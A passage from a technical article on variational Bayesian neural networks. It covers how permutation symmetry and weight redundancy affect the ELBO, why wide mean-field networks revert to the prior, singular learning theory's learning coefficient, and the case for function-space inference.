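This is 0.37‖w‖ for 30 units and 0.09‖w‖ for 512, so copies do become closer relative to ‖w‖ as the network widens.

Overlap, however, depends on distance relative to the posterior's spread, not relative to ‖w‖, which grows with the number of weights. Suppose a network has 784 inputs and 10 outputs, its weights have posterior means of typical size r and standard deviation σ, and different units are unrelated. Swapping two units then changes 1,590 weights by about √2 r each, a total distance of about 56r at any width. With the threshold of 2.9 standard deviations, a typical swap leads to interpolation only if r is below about 0.05σ, which means almost every weight would have to be indistinguishable from zero. Width alone does not cause this, but it is possible in a heavily over-parameterised network, where individual weights can look like draws from the prior.

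A recent experiment suggests that the midpoint between two separately trained posteriors is a poor solution in wide networks. Ryum and Kang (2026), in *Width Can Connect Posterior Means Without Connecting Bayesian Predictions*, trained mean-field versions of ResNet20, an image classifier, on CIFAR-10 at up to 32 times the standard width, and evaluated distributions on the straight path between separately trained pairs. At the greatest width, a single network halfway between the two posterior means still classified fairly well, but averaging predictions over weights sampled around that point lost most of the accuracy.

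The cause was a weaker signal in each layer. Averaging two unrelated weight matrices reduced the squared size of a layer's output, relative to its input, by a factor of about four, while the noise from sampling the weights hardly changed. Halving the standard deviations at the midpoint closed most of the accuracy gap at the greatest width. An approximation that moved to such a midpoint would therefore have to become narrower, which raises its KL divergence from the prior, or fit the data much worse. The evidence is indirect because Ryum and Kang compared separately trained networks (three pairs at each width), not reordered copies of one network.

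### The cost of representing one copy

Even when an approximation fits one copy perfectly, leaving out the others lowers its ELBO. To measure the loss, one can average the approximation q over all orderings:

q_G(w) = (1/|G|) Σ_g q(g⁻¹w)

Drawing from q_G is the same as drawing w from q and then shuffling its hidden units at random. Shuffling changes neither the function nor the prior density, so q and q_G have the same predictions, expected log-likelihood and expected log prior density. The only part of the ELBO that differs is the entropy, −E[log q(w)], which gives

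ELBO(q_G) = ELBO(q) + E_q[log q(w) − log q_G(w)].

The last term is the invariance gap. Kurle and colleagues, like Moore before them, wrote it as KL(q ‖ q_G). Gelberg and colleagues identified it with the mutual information I(g; w), the average information, in nats, that a shuffled draw w contains about the shuffle g that produced it. The gap is therefore at least zero and at most log|G|, the entropy of a uniformly random shuffle. In the chain rule of the previous section, the gap is part of the within-class KL, because q and q_G induce the same distribution on functions.

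Separating out the term in which g leaves the order unchanged gives

I(g; w) = log|G| − E_q[log(1 + Σ_{g≠e} q(g⁻¹w) / q(w))],

where e is the original order. If the copies do not overlap, a draw from q has almost no density under any reordered version, so every ratio in the sum is close to zero and the gap is log|G|. This number does not depend on the means or variances of q. It lowers the ELBO of all non-overlapping approximations equally, so it has no gradient and does not move the optimum.

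For two copies with the same spread in every direction, the gap approaches its maximum quickly:

| Distance between copies (standard deviations) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invariance gap (nats) | 0 | 0.11 | 0.34 | 0.63 | 0.69 |

The maximum is log 2 for two hidden units and grows a little faster than the width of the layer:

| Network | Weights and biases | log\|G\| (nats) | Nats per weight |
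|---|---|---|---|
| 784 inputs, 30 hidden units, 10 outputs | 23,860 | 75 | 0.003 |
| 784 inputs, 512 hidden units, 10 outputs | 407,050 | 2,686 | 0.007 |
| 1 input, five hidden layers of 32 units, 1 output | 4,321 | 408 | 0.094 |

By comparison, holding one weight near 1 with a standard deviation of 0.1 adds 2.3 nats to the KL term, as calculated earlier. In a network with many precisely determined weights, choosing one ordering therefore contributes a small part of the total.

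The constant does matter when comparing networks of different widths by their ELBOs. Doubling a hidden layer from 256 to 512 units raises log|G| by 1,519 nats, which penalizes the wider network even if both make the same predictions. A common remedy is to add log|G| to the ELBO. Moore points out that this is wrong if the approximation covers several modes, because the corrected value can then exceed the log evidence. Adding I(g; w) instead always gives a valid lower bound.

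The same gap appears in PAC-Bayes bounds, which limit a randomised network's error on new data using its training error and a KL divergence between weight distributions. Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, noted that accounting for symmetries would probably improve such bounds, but judged that there were too many symmetries for this to be tractable. With 512 hidden units and the 60,000 training images of MNIST, permutations could reduce the KL divergence by at most 0.045 nats per image.

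### When the gap moves the optimum

The ordinary and symmetrised objectives can prefer different approximations only if the gap varies between them. Let q₁ maximise the ordinary ELBO and q₂ the symmetrised one, and write I₁ and I₂ for their invariance gaps. Since the ordinary ELBO of q₁ is at least that of q₂, the symmetrised ELBO that one loses by using q₁ is at most

I₂ − I₁ ≤ log|G| − I₁.

The right-hand side depends only on the approximation that ordinary training found. If the reordered copies of that approximation barely overlap, I₁ is close to log|G|, and there was almost nothing to gain from training with the symmetrised objective.

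Copies can also overlap without any compromise between different units. If k of a layer's d units have the same distribution under q, reordering them does not change q, and the gap is at most log(d!/k!). Relative to the symmetrised objective, the ordinary ELBO therefore favours approximations with k identical units by at least log k!. Kurle and colleagues described this pull towards identical weights.

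In *Overpruning in Variational Bayesian Neural Networks*, Trippe and Turner (2018) fitted a mean-field Gaussian to a network with 50 tanh units, using data on Boston house prices. In 39 units, the fitted distribution was narrow and near zero for the outgoing weight, and close to the prior for the incoming weights. If the distributions were identical across those 39 units, the advantage from permutations would be log 39!, or 107 nats, which is 2.7 nats per unit. A working unit in this network has 15 weights, including its bias. If q determined each of them as precisely as in the earlier example, the unit would add about 35 nats to the KL divergence.

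Permutations may therefore encourage units to become inactive, but returning a unit's weights to the prior can be a much stronger incentive because it reduces the KL term. Trippe and Turner attribute the inactive units to this reduction alone and do not mention permutations. They also simulated data from a known network and started the approximation at its true weights. Many units still became inactive, so a bad starting point was not the cause.

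The hypothesis of Kurle and colleagues is most plausible for large networks and small data sets. They fitted a network with five hidden layers of 32 units to 128 noisy observations of a wave-shaped function, and the mean-field approximation underfitted severely. The largest possible gap for that network is 408 nats, or 3.2 nats per observation, which is large enough to matter relative to the likelihood, but they did not measure the actual gap. The fit improved when they added fixed connections that break the permutation symmetry, although these connections also change the network itself.

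### Training with sampled permutations

Nobody can sum over 30! orderings, so Gelberg and colleagues estimate the gap from K − 1 random permutations:

I_K = E[log q(w) − log( (1/K) · (q(w) + Σⱼ q(gⱼ⁻¹w)) )]

The sum runs over the sampled permutations g₁, …, g_{K−1}, and the expectation is over both these and w. In training, the algorithm draws w from q, shuffles it K − 1 times, evaluates the density of q at each result, and adds the estimate to the ordinary ELBO. The computation grows in proportion to K. The estimate's average never exceeds the true gap and approaches it as K increases. The estimate also cannot exceed log K, because the term q(w) alone makes the average inside the logarithm at least q(w)/K. With K = 20 the estimate is at most 3.0 nats, while the true gap for 30 hidden units can be as large as 75 nats.

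Missing a constant would not affect training, but the estimator may also miss the overlap between copies, which does. The closest copies usually differ by a swap of two similar units. Of the 2.7 × 10³² orderings of 30 units, only 435 are single swaps, and a random permutation leaves one unit in place on average. If q has almost no density at such shuffled weights, the estimate equals log K for any q and provides no gradient. The estimator can help only when many units overlap at once, for example early in training or when many units are close to the prior. Gelberg and colleagues suggest sampling nearby copies more often, but leave this for future work. They also found that the estimator's variance grows with the size of the network. A larger K reduces the variance but requires more computation, which currently limits the method to small models.

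Their first test used the two-weight network ReLU(w₁x) + ReLU(w₂x), trained on 100 points from the function α|x|. The solutions (α, −α) and (−α, α) differ only in the order of the weights. In plots, the ordinary mean-field Gaussian lies between the two modes, while the symmetrised one covers both. For α = 0.2, symmetrised training reduced the mean squared test error from 0.18 to 0.12 and raised the normalised symmetrised ELBO from −0.031 to −0.019.

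The ELBO results support the method better than the test errors do. Across ten runs, the test errors had standard deviations of 0.19 and 0.16, larger than their averages, so a few bad runs probably dominate those averages. For α = 0.05, the errors were 0.11 and 0.09, both worse than the roughly 0.08 that always predicting zero would give.

The second test classified MNIST digits using networks with one hidden layer. Accuracies are averages over ten runs, with standard deviations:

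| Hidden units | Mean-field | Symmetrised, K = 20 | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 88.38 ± 0.02% | 88.41 ± 0.03% | 0.03 |
| 10 | 93.22 ± 0.02% | 93.22 ± 0.03% | 0.00 |
| 20 | 94.84 ± 0.03% | 94.91 ± 0.02% | 0.07 |
| 30 | 95.43 ± 0.02% | 95.55 ± 0.02% | 0.12 |

At 30 units, the improvement is about five times the standard deviation of either method, but it amounts to only 12 of the 10,000 test images. The standard deviations may also leave out variation between training runs. Gelberg and colleagues describe evaluating the predictions with different random seeds, and 0.02 percentage points would be surprisingly little variation between separately trained five-unit networks. If the seeds affected only the sampling of weights for prediction, differences between training runs could account for the whole improvement.

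The benefit was larger at 20 and 30 hidden units than at 5 and 10, as Gelberg and colleagues had predicted from their theorem on nearby copies. But increasing K from 5 to 20 at 30 units raised accuracy by only 0.02 points. They did not report how much the trained copies overlapped, which would show whether symmetrised training had helped by correcting interpolation. They also tested no network with more than 30 hidden units.

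## Continuous redundancy and the return to the prior

Permutations lower the ELBO by at most log|G|, and by almost the same amount for every approximation whose copies do not overlap. The invariance gap from a continuous redundancy has no such limit. It grows with the number of surplus weights and as the approximation narrows, so it can move the optimum towards the prior. Kurle and colleagues (2022) calculated this effect exactly for a linear model.

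### A model in which only the average matters

Suppose K weights predict a number through their average f:

y = f + ε, where f = (w₁ + … + w_K)/K and ε ~ N(0, σ_y²)

Adding an amount to one weight and subtracting it from another leaves f unchanged, so each equivalence class has K − 1 dimensions. Every weight has the prior N(0, Kσ₀²). The variance grows with K because averaging K independent weights divides their variance by K. The prior on f is therefore N(0, σ₀²) for every K, and exact inference gives the same predictions regardless of K.

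After N observations with average ȳ, the exact posterior of f has mean ȳ · Nσ₀²/(Nσ₀² + σ_y²) and variance σ₀²/(1 + Nσ₀²/σ_y²). If N = 10 and σ₀², σ_y² and every target equal 1, the mean is 10/11 (about 0.91) and the variance is 1/11 (about 0.09).

The gap follows from a rotation of the coordinates, as in the earlier example of one slope written with two weights. One new coordinate points along the average and the other K − 1 are perpendicular to it. The data contain no information about the perpendicular coordinates, so under the exact posterior they keep the prior variance Kσ₀². A mean-field Gaussian that gives every weight the variance v has variance v in every direction, including the perpendicular ones. Let φ = Kσ₀²/v be the factor by which it is narrower than the prior. Each perpendicular coordinate then adds ½[log φ + 1/φ − 1] to the KL divergence, and the invariance gap is

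(K − 1)/2 · [log φ + 1/φ − 1].

The gap is zero at φ = 1, where the approximation has the prior's variance, and it increases with φ. In this model, the gap equals the within-class KL.

Under the same approximation, f has variance σ₀²/φ, so φ must be 1 + Nσ₀²/σ_y² for the predictions to be right. In the example, φ is 11 and the gap is 0.744 nats per surplus weight.

### How much divergence the data can justify

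The prior is itself a mean-field Gaussian, so the best approximation q has an ELBO at least as high as the prior's. The prior's KL term is zero, which gives

KL(q ‖ p) ≤ E_q[log p(D | w)] − E_p[log p(D | w)].

The first expectation cannot exceed its value for a perfect fit with no squared error. With Gaussian noise, the right-hand side is therefore at most

Σₙ [Var_p f(xₙ) + yₙ²] / (2σ_y²),

where Var_p f(xₙ) is the variance of the output under the prior. Kurle and colleagues call this the data-related bound. They state it for any mean-field approximation, but it holds only for those with an ELBO at least as high as the prior's, since the KL divergence of an arbitrary Gaussian has no upper limit.

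The bound does not depend on the number of weights. In the example it is 10 × (1 + 1)/2 = 10 nats. The gap at φ = 11 is 10.4 nats for K = 15, so for K ≥ 15 the gap alone exceeds the bound, and the approximation with the right predictions cannot be the optimum. The bound is slightly loose, since a direct calculation shows that this approximation has a lower ELBO than the prior, which ignores the data, from K = 13.

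### The variance reverts but the mean does not

The best mean-field Gaussian has a simple form here because the exact posterior is Gaussian. If Λ is the inverse covariance matrix of the posterior, minimising KL(q ‖ posterior) gives q the exact posterior mean and gives weight i the variance 1/Λᵢᵢ. In this model

Λᵢᵢ = 1/(Kσ₀²) + N/(K²σ_y²),

and f has variance σ₀²/(1 + Nσ₀²/(Kσ_y²)) under the fitted approximation. Exact inference would give this variance after only N/K observations. With ten observations and 100 weights, the mean-field Gaussian is as uncertain about f as if it had seen a tenth of an observation.

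| Number of weights K | Gap at φ = 11 (nats) | Variance of f under the best mean-field Gaussian (exact: 0.09) | ELBO shortfall of the best mean-field Gaussian (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.09 | 0 |
| 10 | 6.7 | 0.50 | 2.3 |
| 15 | 10.4 | 0.60 | 2.6 |
| 100 | 73.7 | 0.91 | 3.6 |
| 1,000 | 744 | 0.99 | 3.8 |

At K = 100, the optimiser converges to a solution with an error of 3.3 nats in the distribution of f and a remaining gap of 0.2 nats, instead of one with a gap of 73.7 nats.

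The solution published by Kurle and colleagues has the right variance but the wrong mean. Their formula implies an average prediction of ȳ · Nσ₀²/(Nσ₀² + Kσ_y²), which falls to zero as K grows. For K = 100 it gives 0.09, whereas the best mean-field Gaussian keeps the exact posterior mean of 0.91. The standard deviation of that Gaussian's predictions is 0.95, compared with 0.30 under the exact posterior. Their statement that the approximation reverts to the prior is therefore right only for the variance.

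The mean of f does not revert to the prior as K grows, because the KL penalty for shifting it does not depend on K. Shifting all K weights by c adds K · c²/(2Kσ₀²) = c²/(2σ₀²) nats. Narrowing the distribution of f by a given factor requires narrowing the distributions of all K weights by that factor, so the penalty is proportional to K.

### The data survive in the correlations

The exact posterior of a single weight also approaches the prior, as in the large sampled networks described earlier. For K = 100 in the example, each weight has posterior variance 99.1 and prior variance 100, and any two weights have a correlation of about −0.009. Together, these 4,950 correlations reduce the variance of f to 0.09, from the 0.99 it would have if the weights were independent with the same variances. A weight distribution close to the prior therefore does not by itself indicate a failed approximation.

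Reversing the KL divergence would not help. Minimising KL(posterior ‖ q) over mean-field Gaussians reproduces the exact distribution of every weight, but it omits the correlations between weights, so the variance of f is 0.99, slightly worse than the 0.91 from ordinary variational inference.

A Gaussian with a full covariance matrix removes the problem, even though the model remains equally non-identifiable. It can equal the exact posterior, so its ELBO can equal the log evidence for every K. The exact covariance is the prior's diagonal covariance minus a rank-one matrix, so a vector of K additional numbers is enough in place of the full matrix. Rotating the coordinates before making the mean-field approximation would also work.

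Kurle and colleagues point out that a mean-field Gaussian is sufficient for prediction if the objective includes the gap. Adding the gap to the ELBO gives the function-space ELBO, whose maximum in this model is at φ = 11 and the exact mean. The resulting mean-field distribution on the weights is still far from the posterior, but its predictions are exact.

### From the linear model to network layers

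The example is non-identifiable only because its input never changes. The same equations describe a linear regression with K input features in which every observation happens to have all its features equal to 1. The weights in that regression are identifiable. The perpendicular directions are data-dependent translations of the kind described earlier, and it is right to keep the prior's uncertainty along them. The posterior, the best mean-field Gaussian and the numerical gap are the same in both cases. The calculation therefore applies to any directions that the data don't determine, whether or not the cause is exact redundancy.

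Kurle and colleagues extend the analysis to networks through this data-dependent version. For one training example, each unit with K incoming weights has K − 1 directions perpendicular to the previous layer's outputs z, and its weights can move along them without changing its value. They propose averaging the approximation over these directions one layer at a time. Each step would fit one layer, hold the later layers at point estimates, and pass samples of the fitted layer's outputs to the next.

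The extension is less secure than the linear result. With several training examples, a vector perpendicular to one input usually is not perpendicular to another. A first-layer unit with 784 inputs has at least 656 directions that preserve its values on 128 examples, but none once the examples span the input space. The proposed formula, however, calculates a distribution for each example separately and then averages them. Suppose the two inputs are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Together they determine both weights, but the distribution for the first input leaves the second weight at its prior. Half of the draws from the average would therefore reflect only the first observation, and the other half only the second.

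Hidden layers add a further complication because z depends on the earlier random weights, so the perpendicular directions change from draw to draw. Kurle and colleagues did not test any of this on a network, and they say they have not found an efficient way to compute the gap for layered models.

### Wide networks that ignore the data

There is a theorem about real networks, although its proof does not use symmetries. Coker, Bruinsma and colleagues (2022), in *Wide Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks Ignore the Data*, consider fully connected networks of any fixed depth with M units per hidden layer. The activation function must be odd and Lipschitz (its slope is bounded), as tanh is. The noise is Gaussian with fixed variance, all weights have standard Gaussian priors, and each layer after the first divides its weighted sums by √M so that the prior on functions converges as M grows. For any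 fixed data set, the predictions of the best mean-field Gaussian then converge to those of the prior as M grows, apart from the contribution of any output bias. The exact posterior of the same networks still depends on the data in this limit.

For one hidden layer, the argument runs as follows:

1. Under a mean-field Gaussian the layers are independent, so the average output is the product of the average outgoing weights and the average hidden values, divided by √M.
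2. If a unit's incoming weights and bias have mean zero, an odd activation gives it an average value of zero. A non-zero average output therefore needs non-zero means in both layers.
3. The KL divergence contains half the squared length of the means. Combined with the first two steps, and for an activation whose slope is at most 1, this limits the average output at input x to √((1 + ‖x‖²/D)/M) · KL(q ‖ p), where D is the number of inputs.
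4. The data-related bound limits KL(q ‖ p) at every width, so the average output tends to zero. A similar argument makes the variance approach the prior's.
5. Once the mean and variance match the prior's, q fits the data no better than the prior does. The KL divergence must then tend to zero as well.

For example, with ten targets of ±1 and unit noise, the best approximation for a tanh network has a KL divergence of at most 10 nats. If ‖x‖² = D and M = 10,000, the network's average output cannot exceed 0.14. This is a stronger collapse than in the linear model, where the mean did not vanish. In the linear model, the KL divergence needed to produce an average output c does not depend on the number of weights, but with a hidden layer it grows like √M.

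The exact posterior fits the data, yet its KL divergence from the prior satisfies the same data-related bound at every width. The large KL penalty for fitting the data therefore comes from the independence assumption, as in the linear model.

Coker and colleagues also trained networks with one hidden layer on two observations, with targets −1 and +1. Above a width of about 1,000, the average prediction was within roughly 0.01 of the prior's. On several real and synthetic data sets, the error of tanh networks grew with width. The theoretical bounds are much looser than these observations, and Coker and colleagues describe the constants as too loose for networks of the usual widths.

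With more data, the collapse to the prior happens at a larger width. For L hidden layers, their bounds guarantee convergence to the prior only if N^(L+1)/M tends to zero, so the guarantee requires the width M to grow faster than N² for one hidden layer and faster than N³ for two. It remained an open problem whether deeper networks need to be wider or the proof gives looser bounds for them. For logistic and Student's t likelihoods, they proved that the mean and variance converge, but not that the whole distribution does.

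### Why ReLU is different

The theorem fails for ReLU because a ReLU unit has a positive average output even when all its incoming weights follow the prior. Shifting the mean of every outgoing weight by 1/√M costs M × 1/(2M) = ½ nat at any width. For one hidden layer it changes the average output from zero to

√(1 + ‖x‖²/D) / √(2π),

which is 0.40 at x = 0 and 0.80 where ‖x‖² = 3D. Coker and colleagues constructed a data set that lies close to the average output obtained in this way. A ReLU network about four million units wide fitted it, while a network with an odd activation returned to the prior.

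This does not show that wide ReLU networks generally fit well. The half-nat shift produces only multiples of one bowl-shaped curve, and most data sets do not have that shape. On the two-observation data set, the same wide ReLU network stayed close to the prior. On the other data sets that Coker and colleagues tried, wider ReLU networks tended to fit worse but did not always move closer to the prior. Their paper has no theorem describing the best mean-field Gaussian for ReLU networks in general.

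Practitioners often reduce underfitting by multiplying the KL term by a factor below one. Coker and colleagues suggest that this may undo some of the excessive regularisation. In the averaging model, multiplying the KL term by 1/K gives f exactly the right variance but also weakens the prior's appropriate shrinkage of the mean. With K = 100 and N = 10, the mean becomes 0.999 instead of 0.91. A single factor cannot give both the right variance and the right mean, because redundancy multiplies the KL penalty for narrowing f by K but leaves the penalty for moving its mean unchanged.

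### Pruned units

A mean-field network can also return most of its weights to the prior while a few units continue to fit the data. This happened in the network of Trippe and Turner, where 39 of the 50 units became inactive. Their explanation uses the redundancy of dead units. If a unit's outgoing weight v is exactly zero, the posterior of its incoming weights u satisfies

p(u | v = 0, D) = p(u).

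Leaving the incoming weights at the prior is then exactly correct, and a mean-field Gaussian can represent this without any within-class KL for that unit's incoming weights. A working unit has no such solution, because its incoming and outgoing weights usually have to vary together.

Silencing a unit by narrowing the posterior of its outgoing weight to 1% of the prior standard deviation adds 4.1 nats to the KL divergence. This probably still lowers the variational loss if the unused unit would otherwise add a lot of noise to the output. In the networks of Coker and colleagues, the division by √M keeps the total noise bounded as the width grows, so the loss is lower if the outgoing weights stay at the prior too. The two kinds of collapse are therefore compatible, and the scale of the prior helps determine which one occurs.

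During training on the Boston house-price data, the ELBO improved steadily, but the predictions improved at first and then got worse, even on the training set. Trippe and Turner took this as a sign of underfitting. On simulated data, the approximation pruned fewer units as the number of observations increased, which is expected if the data-related bound limits how many units can remain active.

They also compared three Gaussian families on six small regression data sets: one with a single fixed variance for all weights, tuned on held-out data; the usual mean-field Gaussian; and one with a full covariance matrix within each layer. The fixed-variance family was the most consistent, although it is the most restricted. On the yacht data set, its average log probability per test target was −0.70, compared with −1.00 for mean-field and −2.26 for full covariance. Full covariance did worse than mean-field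 on five data sets and about equally well on the sixth.

The success of fixed variances fits the linear analysis, in which the gap depends only on the variances. Fixing them makes the gap constant, so it cannot influence the means. The failure of full covariance is harder to reconcile with that analysis, because full covariance solves the problem in the linear model. But the full-covariance family still omitted correlations between layers, and Trippe and Turner could not train it with the noise-reduction technique they used for the other two families. Poor optimisation may therefore explain part of the failure.

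### A good approximation can exist without being the optimum

*Liberty or Depth* (Farquhar, Smith and Gal, 2020) seems to contradict all this. It proves that a mean-field network with two hidden layers can match any posterior predictive distribution as closely as desired, under mild conditions on the distribution's density and on the activation function. The first hidden layer needs at least one more unit than the input has dimensions, and the second may have to be arbitrarily wide. In the construction, some weights supply random noise, which the rest of the network transforms into the required distribution. The formal result covers predictions at one input at a time, not the joint distribution of the outputs at several inputs.

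Kurle and colleagues resolve the conflict by distinguishing what a variational family can represent from what inference finds. Coker and colleagues describe the global optimum of the ELBO, so even a perfect optimiser would produce the prior's predictions in a wide enough tanh network.

Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their construction may need very wide layers and very small weight variances, both of which can make the ELBO very low. They do not claim that variational inference will find this construction. If it gives 1,000 weights standard deviations that are 1% of their prior values, these weights add at least 4,100 nats to the KL term. With unit noise, unit prior variance of the function and targets of ±1, the KL term at the optimum is at most one nat per observation, so this solution cannot be the optimum with fewer than about 4,100 observations.

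Their experiments address the more practical question of whether deeper networks have posterior modes that are nearly mean-field. In 2020 they drew posterior samples for networks with about 1,000 weights on the task of classifying points from two interlocking half-moons. They fitted two Gaussians to the main mode, one with a full covariance matrix and one with independent weights, and measured the KL divergence from the first to the second. The divergence was large for shallow networks and fell rapidly with depth, although the samples for some depths were less reliable.

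A small divergence of this kind does not guarantee good predictions. In the averaging model with K = 100, the divergence from the exact posterior to the Gaussian with the same individual variances and no correlations is 0.74 nats, or 0.007 nats per weight, but the variance of f under that Gaussian is eleven times too large. This can happen when the error lies in a single direction and that direction determines the function.

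The comparisons on large image data sets are more relevant to prediction. On ImageNet, a mean-field ResNet-18 reached 67.4% accuracy and one with structured correlations reached 66.4%. Two larger networks also showed little difference. But the structured methods were approximations too, and some of the comparisons used Gaussians fitted to the path of ordinary training instead of variational inference. In the later CIFAR-10 experiment by Kobialka and colleagues, posterior sampling was far more accurate than mean-field inference, which suggests that agreement between two approximations is weak evidence that either is close to the exact posterior.

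### The learning coefficient

Singular learning theory, founded by the statistician Sumio Watanabe, describes how exact inference treats redundant weights when the network is fixed and the data set grows. A model is regular if different weights always give different distributions and the data constrain every direction in weight space to second order. Neural networks are singular because they violate these conditions. If some weight setting w₀ reproduces the true distribution, then under technical conditions the log evidence satisfies

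log p(D) = log p(D | w₀) − λ log N + (r − 1) log log N + R,

where the remainder R stays bounded in probability. The statement appears in this form, with the opposite overall sign, in *A note on the learning coefficient of exceptional singularities* (2026). The number λ is the learning coefficient, and r is a whole number called its multiplicity.

The learning coefficient λ measures how quickly the volume of good weight settings shrinks as the required accuracy increases. The volume of weight settings whose KL divergence from the true distribution is below ε behaves like ε^λ, multiplied by a power of log(1/ε) if r exceeds 1. For a regular model with P weights, λ is P/2, so every weight contributes equally to the penalty, whereas redundancy makes λ smaller.

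In the averaging model, λ is ½ for every K because the data constrain only f. In neural networks, λ can fall equally far below half the number of weights. *Variational Bayesian Neural Networks via Resolution of Singularities* (Wei and Lau, 2023) lists a tanh network with 560 weights whose learning coefficient is 8.36, rather than 280, when the true function is zero. With 1,000 observations, the leading penalty on the log evidence is about 58 nats instead of 1,934.

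The coefficient depends on the true function as well as the network. *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024) defines a local version for each weight setting, and the overall coefficient is the smallest of these. Exact values are known for only a few models. In *Singular Learning Theory for Factor Analysis*, Drton, Gross and colleagues (2025) derived them for factor analysis, a linear model that explains correlated measurements through a few hidden variables.

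The two-weight network w₁ tanh(w₂x) shows where the reduction comes from. If the true function is zero, the network reproduces it exactly whenever w₁ = 0 or w₂ = 0. Near the origin, the KL divergence from the true distribution is roughly proportional to w₁²w₂². The region where w₁²w₂² is below 0.0001 covers 5.6% of the unit square. If each weight contributed separately, giving a divergence of w₁² + w₂², the region would cover only 0.008%. *Evidence bounds in singular models* (Bhattacharya, Pati and Plummer, 2020) uses this network as an example and gives λ = ½, half the value for a regular model with two weights.

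Mean-field inference can lose this advantage. In the averaging model, the ELBO of the best mean-field Gaussian falls short of the log evidence by

½[K log(1 + N/K) − log(1 + N)]

when σ₀² = σ_y² = 1. For fixed K and large N, this grows like (K − 1)/2 · log N. The ELBO therefore contains a penalty of K/2 · log N, as if the data had to determine every weight, while the penalty in the evidence is only ½ log N.

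### Mean-field inference in better coordinates

For the averaging model, rotating the coordinates restores the right penalty. For singular models in general, a theorem by Heisuke Hironaka guarantees local changes of coordinates that play a similar role. These changes, called a resolution of singularities, turn the KL divergence from the true distribution into a product of powers ξ₁^(2k₁) ξ₂^(2k₂) ⋯. The prior density, including the volume factor from the change of coordinates, becomes a similar product ξ₁^(h₁) ξ₂^(h₂) ⋯ times a positive function. The learning coefficient is then the smallest value of (hⱼ + 1)/(2kⱼ), and r is the number of coordinates that attain it within one local region.

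Bhattacharya and colleagues proved that mean-field inference in these coordinates recovers the learning coefficient, although the coordinates remain strongly dependent under the posterior. For a divergence of ξ₁²ξ₂², one suitable approximation confines ξ₁ to a range of about 1/√N and leaves ξ₂ close to its prior. The pruned units of Trippe and Turner behave the same way, with the outgoing weight acting as ξ₁. Pruning is therefore a reasonable way to approximate the evidence when the true function does not need the unit, but it causes underfitting otherwise.

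Wei and Lau turned the theorem into a variational family. They start with independent coordinates on the interval from 0 to 1, each with density proportional to

ξ^(2kλ′ − 1) exp(−βξ^(2k)),

where k, λ′ and β are adjustable, and then map the result back to weight space. The coordinates are independent before the map, but the weights are generally dependent after it. If the multiplicity is 1, the best member of the family falls short of the log evidence by an amount that stays bounded as N grows. The proof replaces the random log-likelihood by its average, and it assumes that the network can represent the true function.

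The required map can almost never be computed for a neural network. Wei and Lau therefore replaced it with a learned normalizing flow, so the theorem applies only if the flow learns a suitable map. Their experiments used small models with 14 to 560 weights. With the least flexible flows, the new starting distribution gave clearly better ELBOs than a Gaussian for ReLU and linear networks. More flexible flows reduced the difference, and for tanh networks the Gaussian was sometimes better.

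A variational approximation can have a better ELBO and still predict worse. Under exact inference, the same coefficient λ determines both the penalty in the evidence and the expected prediction error, which is about λ/N. Wei and Lau point out that variational inference can have different coefficients for the ELBO and for prediction. In one of their comparisons, on a tanh network with 230 weights, the new starting distribution had the worse ELBO but the better predictions.

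The two coefficients also differ in the averaging model. With K fixed, the coefficient in the mean-field ELBO is K/2, but the coefficient for prediction is ½, as under exact inference, because the excess variance of f eventually becomes negligible compared with the noise. This takes far more than K² observations. With 100 weights that means far more than 10,000, and with the ten observations in the earlier example the variance of f is still ten times too large.

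## From weights to functions: the argument and the divergence it needs

In the averaging model, a mean-field Gaussian predicts exactly if the optimiser maximises the function-space ELBO instead of the weight-space ELBO. Function-space variational inference applies the same idea to neural networks by measuring the KL divergence between distributions on functions. The argument for it runs as follows:

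1. Only the network's predictions matter.
2. Many weight settings give the same function, and so the same predictions.
3. The weight-space KL divergence penalises an approximation for how it spreads probability among those settings.
4. Variational inference should therefore compare distributions on functions.

Burt and colleagues gave this reason for function-space methods in 2020, and *Generalized Matheron Variational Implicit Processes* (2026) still recommends the function-space objective because it avoids some of the redundancies and symmetries of weight-space inference. Many weight settings provably represent the same function, but the rest of the argument depends on what the user wants from the weights and which approximations the variational family contains.

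### Whether only predictions matter

Some applications need the distribution on weights itself, such as pruning, which deletes weights to make a network smaller. *A Compact Representation for Bayesian Neural Networks By Removing Permutation Symmetry* (2024) first puts the hidden units of all sampled networks in a common order, because mixing different orders inflates the variances of the weights. It then combines the average weights of an ensemble with the variances from Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, and deletes the weights with the highest variance. The pruned networks were significantly more accurate than those that took both the averages and the variances from the ensemble, or both from the sampler.

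A function-space objective cannot guide this kind of pruning. In the earlier two-weight ReLU example, the two approximations induce the same distribution on functions, so their function-space ELBOs are equal. But the standard deviation of w₂ is 0.1 in one and 1 in the other, so a rule that deletes high-variance weights would treat them differently.

Model merging also works on weights. It combines several fine-tuned versions of a model without retraining, often by simply adding their weights. *Knowledge Adaptation as Posterior Correction* (2025) derives one such method, task arithmetic, by using isotropic Gaussian distributions over the weights and leaving out all correction terms. *Variational Model Merging for Pareto Front Estimation in Multitask Finetuning* (2024) proves that more flexible weight distributions give better merged models.

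In continual learning, a network learns tasks one after another, and the posterior from the old tasks becomes the prior for the next. *Bayesian continual learning and forgetting in neural networks* (2025) approximates the posterior with a mean-field Gaussian over the weights. *BECAME* (2025) uses a Laplace approximation to calculate how far to move from the old weights towards the new ones. *Sequential Function-Space Variational Inference via Gaussian Mixture Approximation* (2025) avoids the need for a divergence between distributions over weights by penalising changes in the distribution of the network's outputs at a finite number of chosen inputs.

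Redundancy can add more to the KL penalty in continual learning, where a Gaussian fitted to the old tasks serves as the prior for the new one. Unlike an isotropic Gaussian prior, this prior changes when the hidden units are reordered. Suppose the old tasks left two hidden units with incoming weights near 3 and 1, each with a standard deviation of 0.1. Swapping the units changes no prediction, but the incoming weights alone then add 400 nats to the KL divergence from the new prior. A function-space divergence would add nothing. In practice the penalty may rarely matter, because training usually starts from the old weights and reordering the units would not improve the fit.

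### Whether the weight-space penalty does harm

The penalty is harmless where it is constant, like the log|G| for permutations whose copies do not overlap. One can also remove this constant without leaving weight space. Kobialka and colleagues list several remedies for symmetries, including a 2017 proposal to sort the biases in each hidden layer in increasing order, which leaves a single ordering of the units. This restricts the prior to 1/|G| of its former region, so its density there rises by a factor of |G|, and the KL divergence of an approximation inside the region falls by log|G|.

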